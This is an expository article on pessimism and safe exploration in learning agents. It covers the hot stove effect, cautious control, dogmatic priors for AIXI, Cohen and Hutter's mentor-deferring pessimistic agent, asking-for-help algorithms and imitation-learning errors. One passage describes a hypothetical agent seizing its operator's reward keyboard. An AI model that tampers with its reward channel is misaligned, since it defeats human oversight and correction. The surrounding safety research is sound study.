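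In the first experiment, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. The hot stove effect predicts this bias towards pessimism, but it could also arise because people pay more attention to bad outcomes. So in a second experiment, the researchers told half the players what every refused bean would have done. Among the 208 players analysed, the asymmetry was large in those who learned only from the beans they chose and absent in those who saw every result. Greater attention to bad outcomes should have produced the asymmetry in both groups.

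Two further experiments changed how much players sampled. In one, some players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while others gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second 63%, and the first group's asymmetry was smaller. Players who lost fewer points for a mistake tried more beans, which corrected some of their false beliefs that good beans were bad.

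The fifth experiment comes closest to the two bridge cases. Each of 75 students read a tip, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. The tip was true for some players and false for others. Players falsely told that the beans were good ate them at first, but by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had read a true warning. Players falsely told that the beans were bad mostly kept refusing them through all 15 encounters, and did much worse than every other group when they had to classify them at the end. A minority tried the beans anyway. Among players for whom these beans were good, the number of times a player ate them correlated at 0.89 with how accurately the player later judged them.

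The tip had to be convincing to have an overall effect. In an earlier version with milder wording, the pattern appeared only among players whose first choices followed the tip. Players also showed a second kind of pessimism, which sampling does not explain. They tended to judge an unfamiliar bean as bad if it lay midway between known good and known bad ones, even when they had seen the result of every earlier bean.

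Fazio and colleagues also describe a simulation that helps separate the two effects. A small neural network, which had no human habits of attention, learned the same beans. With feedback on every bean, it classified all of them correctly. When it learned only from the beans it "ate", it still recognised nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, the network showed no extra pessimism about unfamiliar beans. So missing feedback alone can produce the learning asymmetry in a program, while the harsher judgement of unfamiliar beans seems to come from the people themselves.

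Outside the laboratory, other explanations are harder to exclude. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. That fits the theory, but a manager who has lived through a bankruptcy may also have learned, correctly, how damaging one is.

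Rich and Gureckis show in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that a similar bias can arise when people attend to only some features of what they see, even if they keep trying every option. For example, a delivery robot that ignored how wet a ramp was could judge the ramp unusable after a few rainy days.

### Cautious control and turn-off

So far the agent has avoided an option because its estimate was low. Uncertainty alone can have the same effect. Suppose the robot sends its motor a command $u$, and its speed is

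$$y=bu+e,$$

where $b$ is how strongly the wheels respond and $e$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot wants the speed to equal a target $r$. It doesn't know $b$, but has an estimate $\hat b$ with variance $p$. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-r)^2\big]=(\hat b u-r)^2+pu^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The term $pu^2$ acts as a charge on every command, because a larger command multiplies the robot's error about $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $\hat b(\hat b u-r)+pu=0$, so the best command for this one step is

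$$u=\frac{\hat b\,r}{\hat b^2+p}.$$

A controller that ignored uncertainty would use $u=r/\hat b$ instead. Engineers call the one-step rule cautious because it weakens the response when estimates are uncertain (Dey and Moore, 1997, *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*). The rule counts only the next error, so it assigns no value to what a command would reveal.

A larger command reveals more about $b$ because its effect stands out better from the noise. If the uncertainty about $b$ and the noise both have normal distributions, one observation changes the variance to $p'$, where

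$$\frac{1}{p'}=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{u^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The information gained is thus proportional to $u^2$. With $\hat b=r=1$, it falls quickly as uncertainty rises:

| Variance $p$ | Cautious command $u$ | Relative information $u^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The robot therefore learns least about its wheels when it is most uncertain about them. If $b$ is constant, this only slows learning, because each nonzero command still reduces the variance a little. But $b$ can drift as wheels wear and loads change. Its variance then grows between steps, and the small commands may not provide enough information to offset that growth.

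Suppose the noise variance is 4 and drift adds 0.3 to $p$ at every step. With $\hat b$ and $r$ both held at 1 for simplicity, one observation reduces the variance by

$$\frac{p^2}{4(1+p)^2+p},$$

which is always less than 0.25. The variance must therefore rise at every step. Starting from $p=1$, it reaches about 3 after ten steps, and the command falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both trends continue until the robot has almost stopped.

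This is the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. In general, one observation can reduce the variance by at most $\hat b^2r^2/\sigma^2$, so a small estimate or a small target makes turn-off more likely. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) also notes that turn-off usually occurs when the response or the control signal is small. If $\hat b$ happens to reach exactly zero, the command is zero too, and the robot gets no data that could raise its estimate again. Ritschel concludes that the cautious controller suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not time-varying systems in general. Many dual controllers start from the cautious controller and add some deliberate probing, as *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes.

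### The dogmatic prior

An untested fear can keep an agent on a bad policy even if the agent reasons perfectly from its evidence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment. For any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected reward is not too close to zero.

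Leike and Hutter start with any policy $\pi$ and an ordinary prior, which gives the agent a weighted mixture $\xi$ of environments. They add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and if the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They choose weights so that the agent assigns probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\xi$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

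While the agent follows $\pi$, the two environments predict the same thing at every step. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so these probabilities never change. Departing from $\pi$ brings nothing if $\nu$ is true, and at best a reward of 1 if $\xi$ is true, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, so it values any departure at less than 0.01. If it expects 0.02 from $\pi$, it will stay with $\pi$ even if another policy would actually earn it 1. It leaves only when it expects almost nothing from $\pi$.

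This is an extreme instance of case B, and misspecification doesn't cause it. The agent gives every computable environment some weight, so the true one can be among its hypotheses from the start, but the agent never takes the action that would distinguish it from $\nu$. Leike and Hutter recall that a predictor using the same kind of prior makes only a limited number of errors on any computable yes-or-no sequence, and changing the prior changes only that limit. But they show that no such guarantee can hold for AIXI, because a bad prior can keep it from collecting the data that would correct its beliefs.

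Leike and Hutter built this prior to make the agent fail, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such extreme beliefs in practice. But it does show that careful Bayesian updating is not enough by itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to show that the result also holds when the agent's own mixture is not among its hypotheses.

### Agents that act on their most favourable hypothesis

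Leike and Hutter mention optimism, which Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2012, as one way to reduce the problem. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its observations have not ruled out. Suppose the robot in case B thinks that either 50% or 95% of parcels taken over the bridge arrive. A simple reward maximiser weighs both possibilities and may stay in the corridor. An optimistic robot assumes 95%, crosses, and finds that the parcels arrive.

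The logic is clearest when the environment has no randomness and the agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. The agent picks the hypothesis that predicts the most reward and follows the best policy for it. If the predictions come true, the agent gets the predicted reward, which is at least as much as it could have expected under the true hypothesis. If a prediction fails, the agent rules out that hypothesis, which can happen at most $N-1$ times because the true hypothesis never fails. With randomness, one unexpected outcome no longer refutes a hypothesis, and the agent needs enough trials to reject it statistically.

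Optimism works by making the agent test every important error in its beliefs. The agent acts on beliefs that are too favourable, which corrects them, and it relies on an unfavourable belief only after ruling out the favourable ones. Under the dogmatic prior, an optimistic agent would depart from $\pi$ if any hypothesis predicted more reward elsewhere, however little weight that hypothesis had. If $\nu$ were true, the agent would then be in hell.

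### When the first trial is fatal

All the arguments against undue pessimism depend on the agent surviving its mistakes. In case A, the robot loses a few parcels and goes back to the corridor. But if the bridge collapsed under the robot, the same optimism would end its deliveries, and the correction would come too late to help. A trap is a situation from which an agent cannot recover. An agent that tries 100 unfamiliar actions, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to a trap, has only a 37% chance of avoiding every trap.

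Traps also change the value of patience. In the bandit example, a longer future made a test more attractive, because the agent paid for it once and could benefit on every later trip. Now suppose the robot gives a probability $q$ to the bridge delivering 95% and a probability $h$ to its collapsing on the first crossing. Otherwise, the bridge is no better than the corridor. Over $N$ remaining trips, trying the bridge gains about $0.15qN$ parcels on average and loses about $0.8hN$. The number of trips cancels, so the test is worthwhile only if

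$$h<0.19\,q .$$

With $q$ at one half, the risk of collapse must be below about 9%, however long the robot expects to work.

The robot would have to estimate that risk without crossing. Fazio and colleagues point to an old finding about animals that get an electric shock in one part of a cage after a warning signal. The animals learn to move away at the signal, and keep doing so even when they receive no more shocks. Moving away is right if the current is still on, but the animals' experience is the same if the experimenter has switched it off and the fear is groundless. Because an untested fear may be correct, the pessimistic agent with a mentor accepts some missed opportunities.

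## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed this agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* to avoid disasters that nobody has thought to define. They assume very little about its environment, which may contain traps and where the next event may depend on everything that has happened so far. Nobody resets the agent after a mistake. This generality requires so much computation that the agent is a mathematical ideal, which could run only with a very simple set of models.

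### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable set $\mathcal{M}$ of world models, each with a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. After a history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards, it uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior weights $w(\nu\mid h)$. The agent keeps a separate posterior over models of the mentor, which it updates only on steps where the mentor acts.

It then ranks the world models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ brings less likely models into this top set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ and so makes the agent more pessimistic. For each policy, the agent finds the model in the top set under which that policy does worst. It picks the policy whose worst case is best:

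$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h).$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the average discounted future reward, between 0 and 1, if the agent follows $\pi$ from now on and $\nu$ is right.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and works out $X$, the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world. It compares this with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and defers if

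$$X>Y+Z\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=0 .$$

$Z$ is a random positive number, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Because $Z$ is sometimes tiny, the agent has some chance of deferring even when the mentor's apparent advantage is small.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the corridor delivers 80% of parcels and has three models of the bridge:

| Model of the bridge | Weight at first | Weight after three arrivals |
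|---|---|---|
| Delivers 95% | 70% | 98.8% |
| Delivers 30% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Collapses at the first crossing | 3% | 0% |

With $\beta=0.6$, the top set contains only the 95% model, and the robot crosses. With $\beta=0.9$, the top set also contains the 30% model, under which any policy that ever crosses does worse than staying in the corridor. The robot therefore won't cross even once to find out which model is right. With $\beta=0.98$, the top set contains all three models.

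The porter can supply the missing test. Suppose he always takes the bridge and the robot has learned this. With $\beta=0.98$, $Y$ is 0.80. The robot draws the 95% model 70% of the time. $X$ is then 0.95, and the robot defers if $Z$ is below 0.15, which has a 7.5% chance. So it defers on about 5% of trips, and the porter steers it across. If three parcels in a row arrive over the bridge, the 30% model drops out of the top set and the robot starts to cross on its own. Reaching that point takes about 48 trips on average if no parcel is lost. From then on $X$ can't exceed $Y$, so the robot stops deferring.

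### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, assuming that the true environment $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ and the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is among the agent's mentor models. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t})\Big)\ge 0,$$

so in the limit the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability of deferring also goes to zero.

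The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy kept looking clearly better than the agent's own, the agent would defer often enough to see where the mentor's actions lead, and every model that kept substantial weight would come to predict those results correctly. The worst case for the mentor's policy across the top set would then be close to that policy's true value. Since the agent always picks the policy with the best worst case, the mentor's policy couldn't keep looking clearly better than the agent's own.

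Unlike a pure imitator, the agent may also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, earning 1 for heads and ½ for tails, an average of ¾. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Neither result gives a rate. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make useful regret bounds impossible in such general environments. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to this kind of standard because an agent already in a trap meets it easily, since the mentor could do no better from there. A guarantee that the agent avoids traps therefore needs a separate theorem.

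### Never being the first to cause an event

Let $E$ be an event that a program could recognise from the history and the agent's next action, within limits on time and memory that match the model class. The designers need not know what $E$ is. The safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

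With at least this probability, either $E$ never happens or the mentor causes it first. The constant $c_E$ compares the prior weights of the true environment $\mu$ and a model $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. We call $\mu_E$ the warning model for $E$.

Suppose $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 0.1. With $\beta=0.999$, the bound is $1-0.001/0.01=0.9$. With $\beta=0.99$, it is zero, which guarantees nothing. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the warning model, here 1%, so the share of belief the agent leaves out of its top set has to be much smaller than 1%.

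The paper suggests improving these odds by having the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period, so that the true environment gains weight. If $w(\mu)$ rose to 0.5 while $c_E$ stayed at 0.1, $\beta=0.99$ would give a bound of 0.8 instead of zero.

The key step of the proof is that the data cannot separate the warning model from the truth. Until $E$ happens, both give every observation the same probability, so each update multiplies their weights by the same factor:

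$$w(\mu_E\mid h)=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h)\qquad\text{as long as }E\text{ has not happened.}$$

As the true model gains weight, so does the false warning model. Once the warning model's weight exceeds $1-\beta$, it must be in the top set, because the other models' weights can't add up to more than $\beta$. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another policy if one has a worst case above zero. If none does, $Y=0$ and the agent defers to the mentor.

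Bad luck can temporarily lower the truth's weight, which could push the warning model out of the top set. In the example with $\beta=0.999$, the warning model is sure to stay in the set as long as the truth's weight is above 0.01, a tenth of its starting value. In the true environment, the expected value of $1/w(\mu\mid h)$ never changes, so by a standard inequality, the chance that $1/w(\mu\mid h)$ ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten. Hence the probability of at least 0.9 that the warning model stays in the top set.

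The guarantee therefore rests on a false hypothesis that the agent's own caution keeps it from refuting. The same cancellation lets a dogmatic prior keep an agent on a bad policy. Here the designers want the effect, but it applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. The robot's first drive into a stairwell is unprecedented, and so is its first ride in a newly installed lift. The protection also ends once there is a precedent. If the porter causes $E$ and rewards continue, that one observation refutes the warning model, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing $E$.

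Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of an error that might be better left untested. An operator enters the agent's rewards at a keyboard. One world model takes the reward to be whatever number is typed, while another takes it to be the operator's actual satisfaction. The two models agree as long as nobody tampers with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard once to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would judge tampering by the second model, which predicts little reward for it, and would leave the keyboard alone. They advise taking the concern about tampering more seriously than this argument that pessimism would prevent it.

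### If the true environment is not in the class

All these theorems assume that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by allowing enormous classes, such as all environments a computer could in principle simulate. An agent on real hardware would have a much smaller class, and their paper does not analyze what happens if the true environment is outside it. The answers below are inferences from the agent's definition.

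The first kind of error concerns familiar situations. In the misspecified ramp example, the robot's estimate of the ramp's success rate settles at 70%, although the true rate is 90% on dry days and 50% on wet ones. There is also a longer route that works 60% of the time in any weather. The porter takes the ramp on dry days and the longer route on wet ones, so he delivers 75% of his parcels. The robot takes the ramp every day and delivers 70%. In its models, the porter's policy succeeds only 65% of the time, the average of 70% and 60%. $X$ is therefore always below $Y$, so the robot never defers, and the guarantee that it will match the mentor fails undetected.

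The data could reveal this error, but the agent doesn't check its predictions separately for wet and dry days. Such a check would find that half the wet trips succeed, instead of the predicted 70%. After about 30 trips, the likelihood ratio in favor of the true rates would reach 20.

Pessimism may not protect the agent from an error about an action nobody has taken. Suppose the robot's three models predict that the bridge delivers 85%, 90% and 95% of parcels, but it would actually collapse. All three may fit the robot's record perfectly. Even with $\beta=0.9999$, the worst case the robot considers for crossing is 85%, which beats the corridor's 80%, so it drives onto the bridge. Raising $\beta$ can't help, because the agent can be pessimistic only about possibilities that some model in its class contains.

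The mentor's behaviour doesn't warn the agent either. The porter may have avoided the bridge for years because he knows it is unsafe, but the agent's posterior over world models uses only observations and rewards. The agent therefore treats his choices as evidence about what he will do, not about the bridge. If he always uses the corridor, $X$ is 0.80 and $Y$ is 0.85, and the robot doesn't ask him.

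It isn't enough for a warning to be in the class at the start, either. Suppose the robot has two equally weighted models and $\beta=0.99$:

- Model F gives the corridor a success rate of 78% and predicts that the bridge will collapse.
- Model G gives the corridor 80% and the bridge 95%.

The corridor's true rate is 80% and the bridge would collapse, so each model is right about one route and wrong about the other. At first both are in the top set, and the robot avoids the bridge. But each corridor trip gives, on average, about 0.0012 nats of evidence against F. After about 3,900 trips, F's expected share of the weight has fallen below 1%, and F drops out of the top set. The robot then crosses the bridge, because the only model that predicted the collapse was removed for a two-point error about the corridor.

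The warning model in Cohen and Hutter's proof avoids this because it agrees with the truth about everything except the aftermath of $E$. The same idea can work even if all the agent's ordinary models are wrong. Suppose the designer gives every ordinary model a twin with one ninth of its weight, which makes the same predictions until $E$ and predicts zero reward afterwards. Until $E$ happens, each twin keeps one ninth of its partner's weight whatever the agent observes, so the twins together hold 10% of the total. Any top set with more than 90% of the weight must include at least one twin, so an agent with $\beta$ of 0.9 or more would never be the first to cause $E$.

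So caution about $E$ needs a model in the top set that predicts disaster after $E$, and a reason for that model to stay there. Both are possible without realizability. The twins protect only against the events the designer built them for, and they need inputs that show when an action would cause $E$. If the bridge fails only under heavy parcels and the robot has no scale, no twin can distinguish a dangerous crossing from a safe one.

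### When the deferrals stop

A pessimistic agent avoids actions that might turn out badly under any model in its top set, even when they would test its world model. While the agent still defers, the mentor sometimes takes those actions for it, and the results can expose errors about situations the agent would not reach by itself. As the agent defers less often, the data it collects is increasingly limited to situations its own policy reaches.

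The agent may never stop deferring entirely, even though its probability of deferring goes to zero. If it deferred with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the total number of deferrals would grow without limit, but the expected number between the thousandth and millionth steps would be only about seven. The theorem gives no rate, so the actual probability could fall more slowly or more quickly than this.

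If the agent's model class contains the true environment, the decline in deferrals does not hurt its performance in the limit, because the agent has correctly concluded that the mentor has little more to offer. If the class does not contain the true environment, deferrals can also decline because the models share a mistake, as with the ramp. The agent defers when its models predict that the mentor would earn more reward, not when those models fit badly. As it defers less, the mentor has fewer chances to show that the prediction is wrong.

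The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is a pessimistic version of AIXI that also leaves exploratory actions to one or more safe mentors. It defers to them at a rate that falls toward zero and still has low regret compared with an adaptive choice of the best mentor. The paper also claims that the agent "cannot act on misspecification in regimes that the mentors would not enter." The agent's pessimism comes from a universal prior, under which the future becomes ambiguous at moments unlike any in the past. A small class of models may leave no such ambiguity, as with the robot whose models all rated the bridge at 85% or more.

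### Asking for help without a world model

Other work does without a world model. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) criticises the Bayesian approach for needing a prior that contains the true world model, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. The paper's agent instead checks whether it has seen the mentor deal with a similar situation.

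In this setting, the agent gets an input $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and either picks an action $y_t$ or queries the mentor. An action's payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent queries the mentor in a shrinking share of the rounds.

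Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if the share of steps on which an agent queries its mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. Their construction divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

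Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and the risks are as large as the construction allows at its steepest setting. A wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of getting through all the rounds safely is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

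Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that is not too flexible, in a technical sense standard in learning theory. (For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) The other assumption, local generalization, limits how much can go wrong when the agent copies what the mentor did somewhere similar:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

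If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ was safe there, taking that action in a nearby situation $x$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, which it corrects with occasional random queries to the mentor. It draws a policy from this set, and if the mentor has chosen the action that policy recommends in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The candidate policies keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. For $n$-dimensional inputs, up to constant and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

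This agent would have asked before crossing, no matter how good the bridge looked, because it would have had no record of the porter choosing to cross under similar conditions. It also has no wrong world model that could mislead it.

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to environments where actions determine which situations come next and some moves are irreversible. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor ends up permanently in a good state and the agent in a bad one, the agent's regret grows at every step. A comparison that started from the agent's current state would miss this loss, because the mentor would be stuck in the bad state too.

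The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. An algorithm that avoids irreparable errors in general keeps both losses small. The total shortfall over $T$ steps is at most $T+1$ times the bound on irreparable damage, so the average loss per step still goes to zero.

The bounds for the later algorithm show how much depends on the number of dimensions. Over a million steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms, they come to:

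| Dimensions $n$ | Queries, $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | Irreparable damage beyond the mentor's, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 0.93 |

With ten dimensions, the agent may need help on more than half its steps, because its queries have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds only barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could improve them considerably. Still, the bounds give rates for a finite number of steps, and Cohen and Hutter's much more general setting does not allow such rates.

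This work still assumes realizability, but for the mentor instead of the world. The mentor's true policy must be in the agent's class, while the environment can be anything that satisfies local generalization. The drawback is that the agent learns only from what the mentor does and ignores rewards, so unlike the pessimistic agent, it cannot notice that heads gives twice as much reward as tails.

Local generalization can also fail without leaving a trace in the data. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, measuring similarity by size alone would wrongly treat a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one. A robot without a scale would make the same mistake on the bridge. It would treat crossing with a heavy parcel just like the mentor's crossings with light ones, and cross without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs exact distances,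 which is much like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody has such a detector yet.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations but behaves unpredictably elsewhere. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can suffer infinite expected regret. The paper offers a cautious algorithm that learns when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, although its bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can make its average regret go to zero.

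## Agents that imitate a mentor

An imitator tries to choose the actions its mentor would choose. It doesn't seek reward, so it doesn't need a world model for planning. It learns a model of the mentor, which gives the probability that the mentor takes each action in each situation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits this model to a log of the mentor's situations and actions, as in any other prediction task.

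Suppose the porter drives the delivery robot for a month, always taking the corridor and staying within 5 cm of its centre line. The log then contains nothing about what happens on the bridge or how he would steer from 40 cm off centre. The cloned policy will still produce a steering command at 40 cm, but the log has no data to check it against. Testing the policy on a held-out part of the log won't reveal errors there, because that part has the same gaps. A more skilled porter makes fewer mistakes, so his log contains fewer examples of recovering from them.

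### How small slips compound

Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the mentor on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps in situations the mentor reaches. Until its first mistake, the imitator has only been where the mentor would have been. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance that the first one comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon$. After that the imitator may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on all the remaining steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

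$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\epsilon T^2 .$$

If the imitator makes one mistake per 1,000 steps and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps on average in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it lost only one step per mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that for some problems the loss grows with the square of the horizon $T$, the length of the run. They also give a better bound for problems where mistakes are easy to undo. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the mentor takes over straight afterwards, the imitator's total loss exceeds the mentor's by at most $uT\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations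 the *imitator* reaches, which cannot be measured from the mentor's log.

Errors can compound much faster in continuous control, because a slightly wrong steering command shifts the next position, which makes the next command worse. If deviations double at every step, 1 mm becomes about a metre in ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that even when an imitator meets a standard bound on prediction error, the error can still grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure cannot avoid exponential growth in such settings.

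One remedy is action chunking, in which the imitator commits to $k$ actions at a time. If it can predict the mentor well over a whole chunk, the growth factor falls to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over $H=20$ steps, the factor is about a million for $k=1$ and 121 for $k=10$. A policy that chooses each action from an older state gets the same reduction.

### When the untested part never matters

An imitator that stays on the mentor's path never needs to predict what would happen on the bridge. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that staying on the path can also be easier than the quadratic bound suggests.

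The simplest case has a finite list of $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's, and a mentor who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a candidate departs from him somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that it matches him throughout $n$ recorded runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $N$ candidates, any that still match the whole log are likely to have $p$ no larger than about $\log N/n$. If a run can earn at most $R$, the imitator's expected shortfall is then at most about

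$$\frac{R\log N}{n}.$$

With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is about 1.4% of $R$, however long the runs are. If the agent can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows with the length of the run, so the shortfall grows in proportion to that length instead of its square. This requires the imitator to use the same rule at every step, because learning a separate rule for each step makes the shortfall grow with the square again.

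Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and found that the imitators fell no further short of the experts on longer runs when rewards were put on a common scale. The researchers also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, asking the expert for help during learning cannot improve on the imitation method they used. They think such help probably is beneficial in practice, but that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

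So the robot can safely remain ignorant of the bridge if its candidate policies include the porter's, it has seen enough runs, and the building stays the same. Even then, a 1% chance of departing from his path in each run means about five departures in 500 runs, each into situations the log may not cover. A change in the building, such as a closed corridor, can put even the most accurate imitator in an untested situation on its next trip.

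### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, measured what happens when something blocks the usual path. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

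The models produced valid routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal.

Predicting legal next turns is weak evidence that a model has a good map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four played on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-route data as a benchmark because whole routes reveal broken connections that are hard to detect from next-step predictions alone.

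Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the maps implied by the models' routes. They collected routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and added streets to the true map only when the directions required them. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors did not explain the model's map.

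They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides that stayed valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
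| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Given the fall from 99% to 69%, the model seems to have failed on nearly every ride with even one detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If the test rides were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would have left 68% of them with no detour. Checking only the model's ordinary routes would have put its error rate at about 1%.

The random-walk model was trained on routes that wandered into all kinds of positions, so detours differed less from its training data. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in models of the board game Othello. When the researchers forced unusual moves, a model trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly.

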